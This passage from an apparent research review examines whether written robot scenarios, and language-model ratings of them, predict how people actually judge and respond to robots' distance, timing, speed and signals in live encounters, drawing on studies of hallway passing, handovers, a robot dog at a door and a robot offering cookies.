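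Jafari and colleagues found that comfort was significantly but moderately related to the smallest distance between the walker and the robot. When that distance was at least a meter, people were comfortable in 47 of 62 passes, compared with 48 of 83 when the robot came closer. The sideways gap at the moment of passing was not significantly related to comfort, unlike in earlier work by Neggers and colleagues.

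This is weaker evidence against the importance of distance than it seems. The standing participants in Neggers and colleagues' study had to accept the distance the experimenters chose. People who are walking can move aside, and someone who dislikes the robot may stay far from it and still report discomfort. Such people would weaken the relation between distance and comfort even if distance mattered a great deal to them.

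*Look Further (2026)* tested a delivery robot that could detect people from farther away and so react to them earlier. Reacting earlier didn't improve people's impressions of the robot in a residential building with limited visibility, and many participants said in interviews that they barely felt a difference between the robot's behaviors. People may not care about such refinements, or the result may depend on where they are, because someone who first sees the robot as it comes around a blind corner can't see that it has already made room for them.

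### Where the reader stands

A vignette such as "a robot passes behind someone at a desk" puts the reader outside the scene. Like the viewer from above, the reader knows where the robot and the person are and where the robot is going, and has no reason to worry about being hit. None of these experiments included readers, so this comparison is an inference. If it is right, vignette ratings should be closest to the judgments of people some distance away and least reliable for predicting those of the person next to the robot. Writing "a robot passes behind you" might help readers take that person's perspective, but they would still have to imagine the sound and the distance.

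Even if a scenario says that a robot "passes close by," one reader could consider the pass normal and another could consider it an intrusion. Neggers and colleagues cite trials in which about 40% of people were comfortable with a robot closer than 45 centimeters, which is within Hall's intimate zone. They also cite a trial in which older people stopped a small humanoid at 160 to 180 centimeters as the right distance for interacting with it.

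Even an exact distance can mislead readers if they don't know how it was measured. Neggers and colleagues measured their 50 centimeters from the center of the robot to the center of the person. Pepper is 48 centimeters wide and the participants' shoulders were 42 centimeters wide on average, so a robot passing at the side left a gap of only about 5 centimeters. A reader told "half a meter" will probably picture a wider gap, and so a far more considerate robot.

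The score a distance gets also depends on which question people answer. Neef and colleagues had robots pass 80 people in a hallway at 20 to 60 centimeters, or approach them from the front and stop at 50 to 110 centimeters. After each trial, people answered questions about discomfort, safety, whether the robot moved as expected, whether its motion was acceptable and whether it had come too close. Each question is a plausible measure of whether a distance is appropriate, and the answers correlated at 0.42 to 0.81, but average scores differed between questions at every distance. Some difference is unavoidable, since a 3 for feeling unsafe needn't mean the same as a 3 for being too close. But the differences also changed with distance, so no fixed conversion between questions would work.

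A person who isn't in the robot's way may weigh a patient's medicine against a colleague's comfort more fairly than the colleague does, so one could argue that the outside view is the right one for norms. But even a fair outside judgment may not predict how the colleague will react.

Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, describe an imagined case in which a robot's behavior seems different to a reader than to the person it follows. A robot travels along a sidewalk at night behind a tired person on the way home. It moves quietly and keeps a constant, safe distance until there is room to pass. The robot sounds considerate in this description, but the person in front knows only that something is following them, and may be frightened enough to hit it when it speeds up to overtake.

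## Timing, speed and manner of movement

The sentence "the robot hands her a cup" is true whether the robot moves smoothly or haltingly. Several experiments have kept the action the same and varied only how the robot performs it.

A planned robot movement consists of a path, the sequence of positions the robot goes through, and a timing, which sets when it reaches each position. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* that planning software for robot arms concentrates on the path and usually leaves the timing to the controller, the program that drives the motors. People who watch the robot still interpret its timing, whether or not anyone designed it to express something.

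### When the robot acts

*Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018) tested a robot that interrupted 42 people during a building task in a mock factory. When the robot used software that estimated whether a person was open to an interruption, people rated it as more considerate, but they didn't get significantly more work done. The software also made the robot interrupt less often, so the higher ratings may be due as much to fewer interruptions as to better timing.

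Much smaller differences in timing can matter when a person and a robot move together. In *Fast Handovers with a Robot Character* (Pan, Knoop and colleagues, 2019), 18 Disney employees passed a ring-shaped object to a bear-headed robot and took it back. The robot reacted to their movements after 0.03, 0.25 or 0.75 seconds. The 0.25-second delay is close to a human reaction time.

On scales from 1 to 7, people rated the robot about 0.25 points more discomforting with the shortest delay than with either of the others, and 0.33 points warmer with the middle delay than with the longest. (The paper's table of averages seems to have the rows for the shortest and longest delays swapped, but its text and conclusions agree with each other.) These effects are small, roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Still, hardly anyone would think to mention a quarter of a second in a written scenario, or expect a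 robot to make people uncomfortable by reacting too quickly.

A robot can also hand something over while driving past instead of stopping first. In *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), people rated the moving handover higher on every measure except competence. But when asked directly, only 54% preferred it, while 33% preferred stopping and 13% had no preference. One participant would have wanted the robot to stop if it were carrying a plate of food. The best manner therefore depends partly on the action, so a developer can't rate the two separately and add the ratings together.

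### How fast it moves

Pan and colleagues also varied the robot arm's average speed, using 0.37, 0.57 and 0.69 meters per second. The participants' own movements averaged 0.64. Discomfort rose from 2.11 at the slowest speed to 2.53 at the fastest, a difference of almost half a standard deviation. In the team's earlier work, people had preferred faster handovers, but all the handovers tested then were much slower than those between people.

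Haney, Ammons and Choi (2026), in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, studied speed and path together. In a room with a virtual warehouse projected on three walls and the floor, 56 people walked to a shelf and loaded a box onto a wheeled robot that came to meet them. The path to the shelf was either straight or curved around the end of another shelf. After each trial, people rated their surprise and fear from 1 (never) to 6 (very much).

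| Rating | Path | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Straight | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Surprise | Curved | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| Fear | Straight | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Fear | Curved | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.29 |

Speed made a difference only on the curved path, and only at the highest speed. The researchers attribute this to people having a better view of the robot on the straight path. If so, the effect of speed depends on the layout of the shelves, and a description such as "the robot drives quickly to the shelf" isn't enough to predict surprise.

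On the curved path, people trusted the robot most at the middle speed and described it as less reliable and less consistent when it went too slowly or too fast. The slowest robot also held them up, as loading took 5.3 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds at the middle speed.

All the surprise and fear ratings are near the bottom of the scale, and Haney and colleagues caution that people knew the virtual robot couldn't hurt them. A physical robot could produce larger differences. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that close, rapid approaches may make people startle involuntarily.

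### Whether the path shows where the robot is going

Researchers call a robot's motion legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's intention from it, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the intention would expect. The most legible motion maximizes P(intention | motion), and the most predictable motion maximizes P(motion | intention). When a robot and a person are heading toward each other in a corridor, driving straight ahead is predictable to someone who knows that the robot is going to the far end, but the person can't tell on which side it will pass. Swerving left early makes the passing side clear but slightly lengthens the path.

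In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth in a hallway two meters wide while a slim wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met the robot under five different controllers and afterward rated its competence and their own discomfort from 1 to 9. The last column of the table shows how long before their closest approach the person and robot were on course to pass at a comfortable distance.

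| What the controller does | Competence | Discomfort | Pass settled (seconds before closest point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates the passing side that is already emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 |
| Signals the side the person seems less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 |
| Signals a side chosen at random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 |
| Avoids collisions without signaling | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 |
| Signals its destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 |

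The highest and lowest competence ratings for this one action are 1.13 points apart, but this may be mainly because people liked a robot that got out of their way, rather than because its movements were legible. The controller that signaled a random side settled the pass much earlier than the one that didn't signal, yet people rated the two equally competent. They gave higher ratings only to the controllers that adapted to the person's movements. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go, they gave similar answers for all five controllers. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive controllers combine clear signals with accommodation.

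The experiment also involved an easily described norm about which side to pass on. The person and the robot passed each other on the same side in 69% of encounters, which suggests that people were following a convention. Encounters with the destination-signaling controller followed it most often (81%, compared with 76% for the controller that didn't signal), but neither controller got high ratings. A vignette saying that the robot "keeps to the usual side" would have described these passes accurately but would have been a poor guide to how people rated them.

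Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings of the three controllers no longer differed significantly, but they still walked more smoothly next to the robot when it used the controller that exaggerated the emerging side. Distracted people may adjust to how a robot moves without having an opinion about it.

### Pauses, turns and announcements

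Zhou and colleagues studied hesitation by showing forty online participants a robot arm carrying a cup to a handover point. The path was always the same, but the arm moved fast or slowly and either paused on the way or didn't. Pausing made the robot seem less competent and less confident, its disposition more negative and its motion less natural. The reported test statistics imply that, after allowing for speed, pausing accounted for 13% to 29% of the variation in these four ratings. When the arm moved faster, it seemed more confident and the cup seemed lighter, but the arm didn't seem significantly more competent.

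The researchers explain the effect of pausing with a mathematical model of what observers infer:

1. The observer assumes that the robot wants to finish soon but also wants to be sure of its surroundings.
2. The observer also assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings better when it moves slowly, and best when it stands still.
3. A robot that was already sure would have little to gain from stopping.
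4. If the robot stops, the observer therefore concludes that it was probably unsure.

Across eight timings, this model's predictions correlated with people's average confidence ratings at 0.86. Similar models reached 0.93 for the cup's weight and 0.90 for naturalness. Eight timings is a small sample, and the researchers chose the models' settings to fit these data, but fitting the models to random numbers in the same way gave average correlations of only 0.18 to 0.30. Impressions of manner are therefore somewhat predictable, but predicting them requires the timing as an input.

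A pause might also make a robot seem thoughtful. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe, 2025), ten people watched a robot arm move a board game piece along a fixed path, and rated the robot as more intelligent when it stopped longer before lifting the piece. The same people later watched the movements on video. The researchers found two significant effects live and one on video, and concluded that physical presence strengthens the effects. But six changes in timing and seven ratings gave 42 possible effects in each medium, and about two of these would be significant by chance alone at the usual 5% level. A larger study is needed to test both the effect of the pause and the difference between live and video viewing.

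*Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* gives better evidence that a small gesture can matter. In the narrow store aisle, people found the robot clearly warmer and more likable when it rotated its body to make room. Moving forward during the crossing instead of waiting made it seem only slightly warmer and no more likable. Pan and colleagues also cite experiments in which handovers went better when the robot used its gaze as a cue. In the virtual reality study by Agrawal and colleagues, the nod made a robot seem more sociable.

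Robots can also signal what they are about to do. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, made 78 short videos of a four-legged robot that was about to turn, pass someone, start moving or let a pedestrian cross. In each situation the robot took the same basic path but gave different signals. Each of 210 people watched ten videos and predicted the robot's next action from six options.

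| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase on the robot | 88% |

The high scores for phrases are unsurprising, since phrases such as "turning left" contain the answer. Body movement tripled the number of correct predictions but made people slightly less confident in them. Trust averaged about 4.5 out of 7 without a signal and just over 5 with speech or text, but the differences weren't significant. People can apparently predict a robot's actions much better without trusting it much more.

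### How large the differences are

The scales in these experiments measure different things, so comparisons between them are rough. The table shows the largest significant difference for each feature as a share of its scale's range.

| Action | What varied | Rating | Difference | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing someone in a hallway (Goyal and colleagues) | Controller | Competence | 1.13 | 14% |
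| Coming to be loaded, curved path (Haney and colleagues) | Speed | Surprise | 0.41 | 8% |
| Exchanging an object (Pan and colleagues) | Speed | Discomfort | 0.42 | 7% |
| Exchanging an object (Pan and colleagues) | Reaction delay | Warmth | 0.33 | 6% |

The effects of manner are about as large as GPT-4.5's average error on the 555 written scenarios, which was 0.68 points on a scale from 0 to 9, or 8% of the range. They are far too small to make fighting in church more acceptable than drinking water in a park, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two similar robot actions.

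The figures could be too high, because picking the largest difference from each experiment favors differences inflated by chance. They could also be too low, because researchers can't let a heavy robot speed toward volunteers, so the experiments largely leave out the movements people would mind most. The hallway robot never exceeded 0.33 meters per second, less than a third of the participants' average walking speed, and the warehouse robot was virtual.

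None of the experiments in the table asked people how appropriate the robot's behavior was. The interruption study examined how suitable people found the robot's social behavior, but it varied both the number and the timing of interruptions. There is therefore stronger evidence that manner affects people's impressions of a robot than that it affects their judgments of what a robot should do.

### Which physical features people respond to

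Developers who can't run a survey after every change often rely on numerical measures of a robot's path. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, examined how well such measures track people's ratings. They recorded a real robot in eight situations, such as overtaking someone in a corridor, with three controller settings in each. They turned the 24 runs into animations seen from above, and 70 people rated them from 1 to 5 for unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and foresight in avoiding people.

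Ratings differed significantly between the three runs in all eight situations. This is the broadest evidence that people judge the same action differently depending on how the robot performs it, since the other experiments each covered only one or a few actions. Trepella and colleagues don't report how much of the variation in ratings lay between situations and how much between runs. Those figures would give an estimate of the share of variation that lies between descriptions.

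Of the eleven numerical measures, those that best tracked the ratings were the robot's distance from the nearest person, the time it spent in people's intimate and social zones, its average speed and the time it took to reach its goal. The distance measures were related to unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight, but speed was related only to foresight. The robot's total turning didn't track smoothness, although the researchers had expected it to. Social work, a more elaborate measure that uses positions and velocities to estimate how much a robot disturbs the people around it, didn't track any of the four ratings well.

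The researchers also sorted the runs into two groups, once by their ratings and once by the numerical measures, and scored how well the two groupings matched on an index where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. With all eleven measures, the index was −0.04. The best of 2,047 combinations of measures reached 0.54, but with so many combinations and only 24 runs, some are bound to fit by luck.

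An animation from above also favors distance and speed, because it shows them clearly but leaves out the sound of the motors, the robot's bulk and any glance or greeting. Distance may be the most important feature in a real corridor too, but if motor noise mattered more, this method couldn't have shown it.

### Who decides the manner

In a typical robot that uses a language model, the model chooses an action, such as taking medicine to a certain room. A planner finds a path, and a controller sets the speed and direction many times per second.

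The hallway experiment shows how much this leaves undecided. Twenty times per second, the controller compared 250 possible movements over the next three seconds by their cost:

J = a_F J_F + a_L J_L

J_F covers safety, efficiency and obstacles. J_L falls as the movement makes the robot's intention easier to infer. The weights a_F and a_L determine how much each term counts, and the controller that didn't signal left out J_L. If a language model approves "drive to the other end of the hallway", that approval covers all five controllers, including the one that people found least competent. The engineer who chose the weights and defined the intention had more influence on the ratings than the model would have had.

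Social considerations can also enter at this lower level. *Online Context Learning for Socially Compliant Navigation* (Okunevich, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that repeatedly chooses between 80 combinations of speed and direction. It scores each option for progress and safety, and adds a bonus if a small neural network classifies the resulting path segment as social. The network learned from recordings of people walking and can keep learning from the people around the robot. In the most difficult simulated tests, this improved performance by 8% over earlier methods. The network uses only positions and velocities, so it can make a robot move more like a pedestrian, but it has no information about the robot's task or setting, such as a medicine delivery or a funeral.

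Some newer robots use a single model to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Even with these robots, someone who rates the instruction has not rated the movement.

### Knowing a norm and carrying it out

A robot can fail because it doesn't know a norm or because it doesn't manage to follow it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a simulation. A newcomer, controlled by a language model, enters a small community such as a café or a clothing store. The community has a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as waiting between moves in a certain rhythm. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the simulation marks it with a red X. After 200 steps of watching and trying, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without any violations.

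GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, succeeded in 44.0% of these tests when it had to work out the norm and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of the difficulty was in working out the norm. Claude Opus 5 did best without being told the norm, succeeding in 55.3%. Even when told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol failed some tests, whereas a conventional planning program with the same information passed them all. For norms about how or when to act, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate from 45.5% to 84.8%.

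The models learned mainly from their own penalties and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed it had to stay away from members of other groups, and it kept this belief while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without penalty. It revised the belief only after receiving a penalty itself. A hospital robot that learned this way would have to annoy people before it improved.

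*NormGym* doesn't test the speed or smoothness of movement. The newcomer can only wait or move one square up, down, left or right, so it can't go too fast or brush against a chair.

### Writing the manner into the vignette

If descriptions leave out manner, researchers could add it, for example by writing "the robot slowly hands her the cup after a short pause." No published study appears to have tested whether such details bring readers' or models' ratings closer to those of people who watch the movement.

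The closest evidence is in a footnote by Zhou and colleagues, who asked 61 people in a preliminary study to describe how a robot arm had moved a cup. Some answers mentioned speed, such as "move the cup slowly away from the table," but the researchers found the answers too literal to be useful and didn't analyze them. People can evidently describe some of the manner in which a robot moves, but nobody has checked whether someone who read such a description would judge the movement the same way as the person who wrote it.

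One obstacle is that words for manner are relative. The slowest arm in the bear experiment was faster than the arms in earlier handover studies, so the same movement could be "slow" in one laboratory and "fast" in another. Exact figures would avoid this problem, but few readers can picture the difference between a reaction after 0.25 seconds and one after 0.75. Zhang and Soh found that older language models also had trouble with figures when given distances in meters.

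Many of these words also contain a judgment. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to characterize the robot itself, "careful," "cautious" and "deliberate" were among the most common words for slow movements. Others called the robot "hesitant," and the researchers found it hard to distinguish hesitation from deliberation. A vignette writer who chooses "carefully" has already judged the slowness to be good. Readers and models will probably agree, which will look like evidence that they can judge the movement.

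A model's ratings also have to change when a few added words change the meaning of a scenario. In the older models that Schröder and colleagues tested, the ratings barely changed. Researchers could easily test current models by comparing their ratings of the same action with and without "slowly," but a sensible change would only show that the model processes the word correctly.

Adding details to a written scenario seems most promising for features that come in a few distinct forms, such as whether the robot asks before it passes, stops before it hands over a plate or waits until someone has finished speaking. A sentence can convey these almost completely, but it can't convey as fully how abruptly the robot brakes.

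## From saying a robot is acceptable to acting as if it is

A hospital that surveys visitors about its delivery robot ultimately wants to know whether they will make room for it, hold a door for it or switch it off when they meet it. Most of the evidence so far consists of ratings, which don't commit people to acting in any particular way. A few studies have recorded both what people say about a robot's behavior and what they do when they meet it.

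### A robot dog at a door

Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *VID2REAL HRI*, filmed a four-legged robot from a passer-by's point of view. The robot walks up to a building and needs someone to press the button that opens the doors. In one version, it stops and waits. In another, it says, "Excuse me, can you open the door for me?" In a third, it turns its head toward the passer-by and then back toward the door, and in a fourth it speaks and turns its head this way.

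In an online study, 385 people in the United States watched all four videos in random order and imagined being the person meeting the robot. After each video, they rated the robot's social intelligence from 1 to 5 on eight statements, such as that it notices when people do things. They also rated how closely the person's response in the video matched how they would have responded.

The researchers then had 26 other people walk up to the same entrance. Half met the silent robot and half met the one that turned its head and asked.

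| The robot | Social intelligence (video) | Would have responded the same way (video) | Social intelligence (live) | Opened the door (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits silently | 3.15 | 3.37 | 3.43 | 1 of 13 |
| Turns its head | 3.60 | 3.70 | – | – |
| Asks | 3.61 | 4.28 | – | – |
| Turns its head and asks | 3.83 | 4.38 | 3.95 | 11 of 13 |

The ratings of social intelligence carried over well from video to live. In both, people rated the robot that turned its head and asked higher than the silent one, and the live averages were within 0.3 points of the video averages. But the live difference was only just significant (p = 0.047), and with only two versions, even unrelated ratings would agree on the order half the time. The difference in helping is much clearer.

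The viewers' ratings did not predict the level of helping. Their average of 3.37 is above the middle of the scale, so they leaned slightly toward saying that they would have let the silent robot in, but only one of 13 people actually did. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share of helpers is unlikely to be above 36%, so it would have been wrong to take 3.37 to mean that about half of passers-by would help.

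### Why the video question and the open door differ

The two measures differ in kind, because a rating of 3.37 is an average degree of agreement, and groups with very different shares of people willing to help could have the same average. Viewers' ratings of the silent robot also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.35 points.

More importantly, viewers knew what the robot wanted. They must have seen a response to be asked about responding the same way, and the response in the video was to open the door. Because the order of the videos was random, two thirds of the viewers had also heard the robot ask for help in another video before they saw the silent version. A passer-by who finds a silent robot at an entrance has to work out what it wants, and Hauser and colleagues' first recordings had already suggested that pedestrians might not realize the robot was seeking their attention.

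People often fail to do what they say they would because it takes time or effort, but pressing a button takes only a second. The 12 people who left the door closed may therefore have had nothing against the robot. If they didn't understand what it needed, their inaction is weak evidence of whether they accepted it. Meeting a robot in person doesn't generally make people less willing to help, either. In the book-moving experiment described earlier, people were more willing to follow an odd request when the robot was in the room.

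Viewers in Hauser and colleagues' study rated the robot that asked and the robot that turned its head as almost equally intelligent. The researchers calculate that it would take 6,902 participants to tell the two apart on this measure. Yet the two versions differ by 0.58 points on the question about responding. A spoken request apparently makes people readier to help without making the robot seem smarter. This seems to complicate the researchers' conclusion that people are more likely to help a robot that seems more socially intelligent, since ratings of intelligence would poorly predict which of these two robots people help through the door.

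The live sample was small and young, with an average age of 21. Participants knew they were in a study, and the researchers had told them where to start and which way to walk. A hidden researcher steered the robot while another pretended to start it from a laptop, but the robot still sometimes missed the right moment. Some participants heard the request without seeing the head turn, so the live results can't separate the effect of the gesture from that of the words.

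Nobody in this study judged a written description. Someone who read "A robot dog waits for someone to open the door" would have known what the silent robot failed to communicate, so readers might overestimate helping at least as much as the viewers did.

Stated judgments can also conflict with each other. In *What's That Robot Doing Here?*, an earlier study of encounters with robot dogs, interviews suggested that people reacted well to having another human present, but the questionnaire results contradicted this. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* reports two online studies of strategies a robot could use to get people to do what it asks. In public settings, politeness and trust predicted whether people found a strategy acceptable, while the robot's interpersonal power predicted whether they would comply. If that holds outside a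 questionnaire, a robot could get people to move by using a strategy they find unacceptable.

### A free cookie

*Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) compared a written scenario with an encounter in which people didn't know they were in a study. In the scenario, 466 Americans read that a robot or a person offers them a leftover cookie during a walk. In some versions, the offer also included two dollars for eating it. A photo showed either the small humanoid robot Nao or a young man with a box of cookies. Readers then chose whether to eat the cookie.

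In the field study, the same robot and man made the same offers at a university in New Zealand. Nao stood on a table and called out to passersby while a researcher controlled it from a few meters away. The final sample was 224 people. The researchers' statistical model implies these acceptance rates.

| Offer | Scenario | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, cookie | 53% | 61% |
| Robot, cookie and $2 | 40% | 30% |
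| Person, cookie | 26% | 65% |
| Person, cookie and $2 | 12% | 24% |

In every comparison, people were less likely to accept the cookie when it came with money. The researchers explain this by "phantom costs", hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer is unreasonably generous. Some suspected that the cookie was poisoned. A developer who had tested the two offers only in written scenarios would still have correctly chosen the one without money.

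For the robot, the differences between scenario and field were not statistically significant. But with only 56 and 60 people in the two field groups, the true differences could still be considerable. The 95% confidence interval for the plain cookie runs from 8 points lower in the field to 23 points higher. For the cookie with money, it runs from 24 points lower to 5 points higher.

Readers were about twice as likely to take a plain cookie from the robot as from the man. That difference did not carry over to campus, where people accepted about equally often from both.

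People's explanations suggest why. Of the 235 readers who imagined the man, 126 mentioned that they don't take food from strangers, compared with only 5 of the 108 people who met him. For the robot, the numbers were 38 of 231 readers and 1 of 116 people on campus. Refusing food from strangers is a familiar norm, and it seems to have influenced readers far more than people who met the man or the robot. In contrast, 25 people in the field but only one reader mentioned not being hungry, presumably because readers who imagined the walk didn't also imagine having just eaten.

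The medium can't fully explain these differences. The readers were American adults with an average age of 38, while the people on campus were mostly students in New Zealand, where, as Lebrun and colleagues note, people trust each other more. A stranger at one's own university is also more familiar than someone encountered on a walk in an unspecified place.

The field percentages leave out the 388 people who noticed the robot while it was calling out but kept walking, and the 17 who did the same with the man. If we count them as not accepting, about 10% of the people the robot addressed took its cookie, compared with 38% for the man. This is a rough comparison, because many of those who walked on never heard the offer and some may not have realized that the robot was talking to them. Still, it reverses the scenario result, in which the robot did better. This couldn't have shown up in the scenario,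 which begins with a robot that already has the reader's attention.

It also gave readers only two options. On campus, 21 people stole cookies from the robot, while nobody stole from the man. Eight repeatedly pressed the robot's power button.

### What passers-by do

Most people who come across a robot in public receive no offer or request from it and just have to get past it. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022), in *Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public*, observed people around a large cleaning robot in a train station. Most noticed it, about a third ignored it, and about a quarter changed their pace or path to avoid it. In *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), a field study of a different robot, most people who noticed it stared at it without slowing down.

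It is hard to tell from such behavior what people think of a robot, since people also step around puddles.

On city streets, robots depend largely on people to make way for them. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked alongside delivery robots, found that people consistently had to give way, while the robots rarely moved aside first. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) similarly describes street robots as being "granted passage" by the people around them.

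Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, analyzed six hours of video of cleaning robots at a large European airport. The robots were technically proficient but disrupted people's movements because they couldn't recognize who was walking together or what people used a particular spot for. In one recurring difficulty, which the researchers call the halting problem, a robot stops abruptly, a person stops in response, and neither the person nor anyone behind them can tell whether the robot is waiting for them to go first.

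An operator who counts collisions and cleaned floors would record all of this as success. People's behavior can therefore look more accepting than their opinions, because they have to either wait or walk into the robot, although at the door their behavior looked less accepting.

People are freer to refuse a robot in a place that belongs to them. *In the Wild HRI Scenario* describes a robot that approached office workers without warning. Thirteen refused to interact with it, including one who put his headphones back on, and the occupants of one office were very angry to find it in their doorway. Few commuters would think of a station concourse as theirs to defend. People's actions probably reveal more about their judgments when refusing is easy.

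Other people can also change what a robot's behavior seems to mean. For *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, Rudaz and Licoppe (2025) recorded 200 interactions with the humanoid robot Pepper at a science museum in Paris. In one, a visitor asks for a joke, but the robot keeps dancing. Two bystanders explain that it hasn't finished its dance and that the visitor is disturbing it. The robot then tells him to say "stop dancing" if he wants it to stop. When he says this, it replies that it can't because it isn't dancing. Everyone laughs, and a bystander says the robot is trolling him.

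In another, a girl laughs near the robot, which doesn't recognize the sound as words and says, "Excuse me?" The adults with her treat this as a reminder that she hasn't introduced herself, and she tells the robot her name.

In both cases, bystanders reinterpreted a malfunction as reasonable behavior within seconds. Someone who reads "the robot keeps dancing when a visitor asks it for a joke" has no bystanders to do this and might well rate the robot as rude or broken. Rudaz and Licoppe searched their recordings for moments of this kind, so their examples show how bystanders reinterpret a robot's behavior but not how often they do.

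### Mice and citizenship

Research on people's own choices offers some guidance on when what people say predicts what they do. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had students rate ten written dilemmas in which someone can save a group of people by sacrificing one. A week or two later, 192 of these students came to a laboratory, one at a time, and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation.

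Students who only read about the mice were twice as likely to spare the single mouse as students who had live mice in front of them. In the laboratory, students' ratings of the ten dilemmas didn't significantly predict who would press the button, but they did predict how much the students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggests that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable option because they don't have to live with the result. The readers who wouldn't take a cookie from a stranger fit this explanation.

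Critics found weaknesses in the second result. The ratings did predict what students said they would do when they only read about the mice. But in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) concede that this relationship did not differ significantly from the one between the ratings and real choices, and that their samples were too small to establish whether the two differ. They also point out that the laboratory group was large enough to have a 97% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one among readers. A strong link between the ratings and real choices is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is quite possible.

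The written dilemmas differed from the real choice both in medium and in their victims, who were humans instead of mice. None of the students in the laboratory had said beforehand what they would do about mice, so the study can't show whether people do what they said they would in exactly the same situation.

A study of voting is more encouraging. *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey responses with the results of Swiss municipal referendums on foreign residents' applications for citizenship. Voters had received a short written description of each applicant. The researchers gave survey respondents similar descriptions and measured how much each characteristic of an applicant changed their support. The best design, which showed two applicants side by side, produced estimates that were on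 average within about two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

One difference between the two studies is that the Swiss voters, like the survey respondents, decided on the basis of a text. They had time to read it, and the applicant wasn't standing in front of them. The survey reproduced nearly all the information the voters had, whereas the written version of the mouse experiment left out the mice and the ticking timer. In this respect, meeting a robot in a corridor is much more like the laboratory experiment than the referendum.

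Bostyn and colleagues tested whether a person's answers predict that person's actions, while Hainmueller and colleagues tested whether changing a description has the same effect on hypothetical and real choices. Robot developers mostly need the second kind of result, because they want to know which of two behaviors more people will go along with. They can often learn this without predicting what any particular visitor will do. The dilemmas' failure to predict individual choices is therefore weaker evidence against robot vignettes than it first appears.

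The robot studies fit this distinction fairly well. Two dollars is the same amount in a written scenario as in a robot's hand, and its effect carried over from the scenario to the campus. A sentence and a photo convey much less of what it is like when a friendly young man offers a cookie in person, and the comparison involving him failed. Written scenarios might therefore predict actions best when two options differ in something that a sentence can state completely and that people can't miss when they meet the robot. A spoken request meets both conditions, but a turn of the head doesn't, since some participants overlooked it. This is a conjecture from a handful of studies, none of which set out to test it.

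The stakes may also matter. Colman, Gold and Pulford note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they compared imagined and real choices before Bostyn and colleagues did. Bostyn and Roets say that one of those earlier experiments concerned the distribution of donated meals, and suggest that people may treat withholding a benefit differently from inflicting harm. Most encounters with robots involve only a small inconvenience or favor.

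### After the first encounter

Many of the people in the live studies had probably never met such a robot before. Lebrun and colleagues saw this novelty excite some people, who were visibly pleased that a robot was talking to them, and make others wary. A few made a detour of more than ten meters. One man came back several times a day to greet Nao, even though the experimenter had told him that it wasn't autonomous.

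First encounters with robots are reputed to go well, which some researchers call the "wow effect". Rudaz and Licoppe object that this label hides the effort people around the robot put into making sense of what it does. If they are right, a robot's reception could worsen once bystanders stop explaining its mistakes, even if the robot stays the same.

Over time, people also learn what a robot needs. Someone who has once heard the robot dog ask for the door will probably understand when it stands there silently the next morning, so more than one person in 13 might help. But people may tire of being asked. Eleven of 13 opened the door the first time they were asked, which is little evidence of what they would do the fortieth time. Someone reading a scenario knows what the robot is for, as a regular visitor would, but like a newcomer has never been delayed by it.

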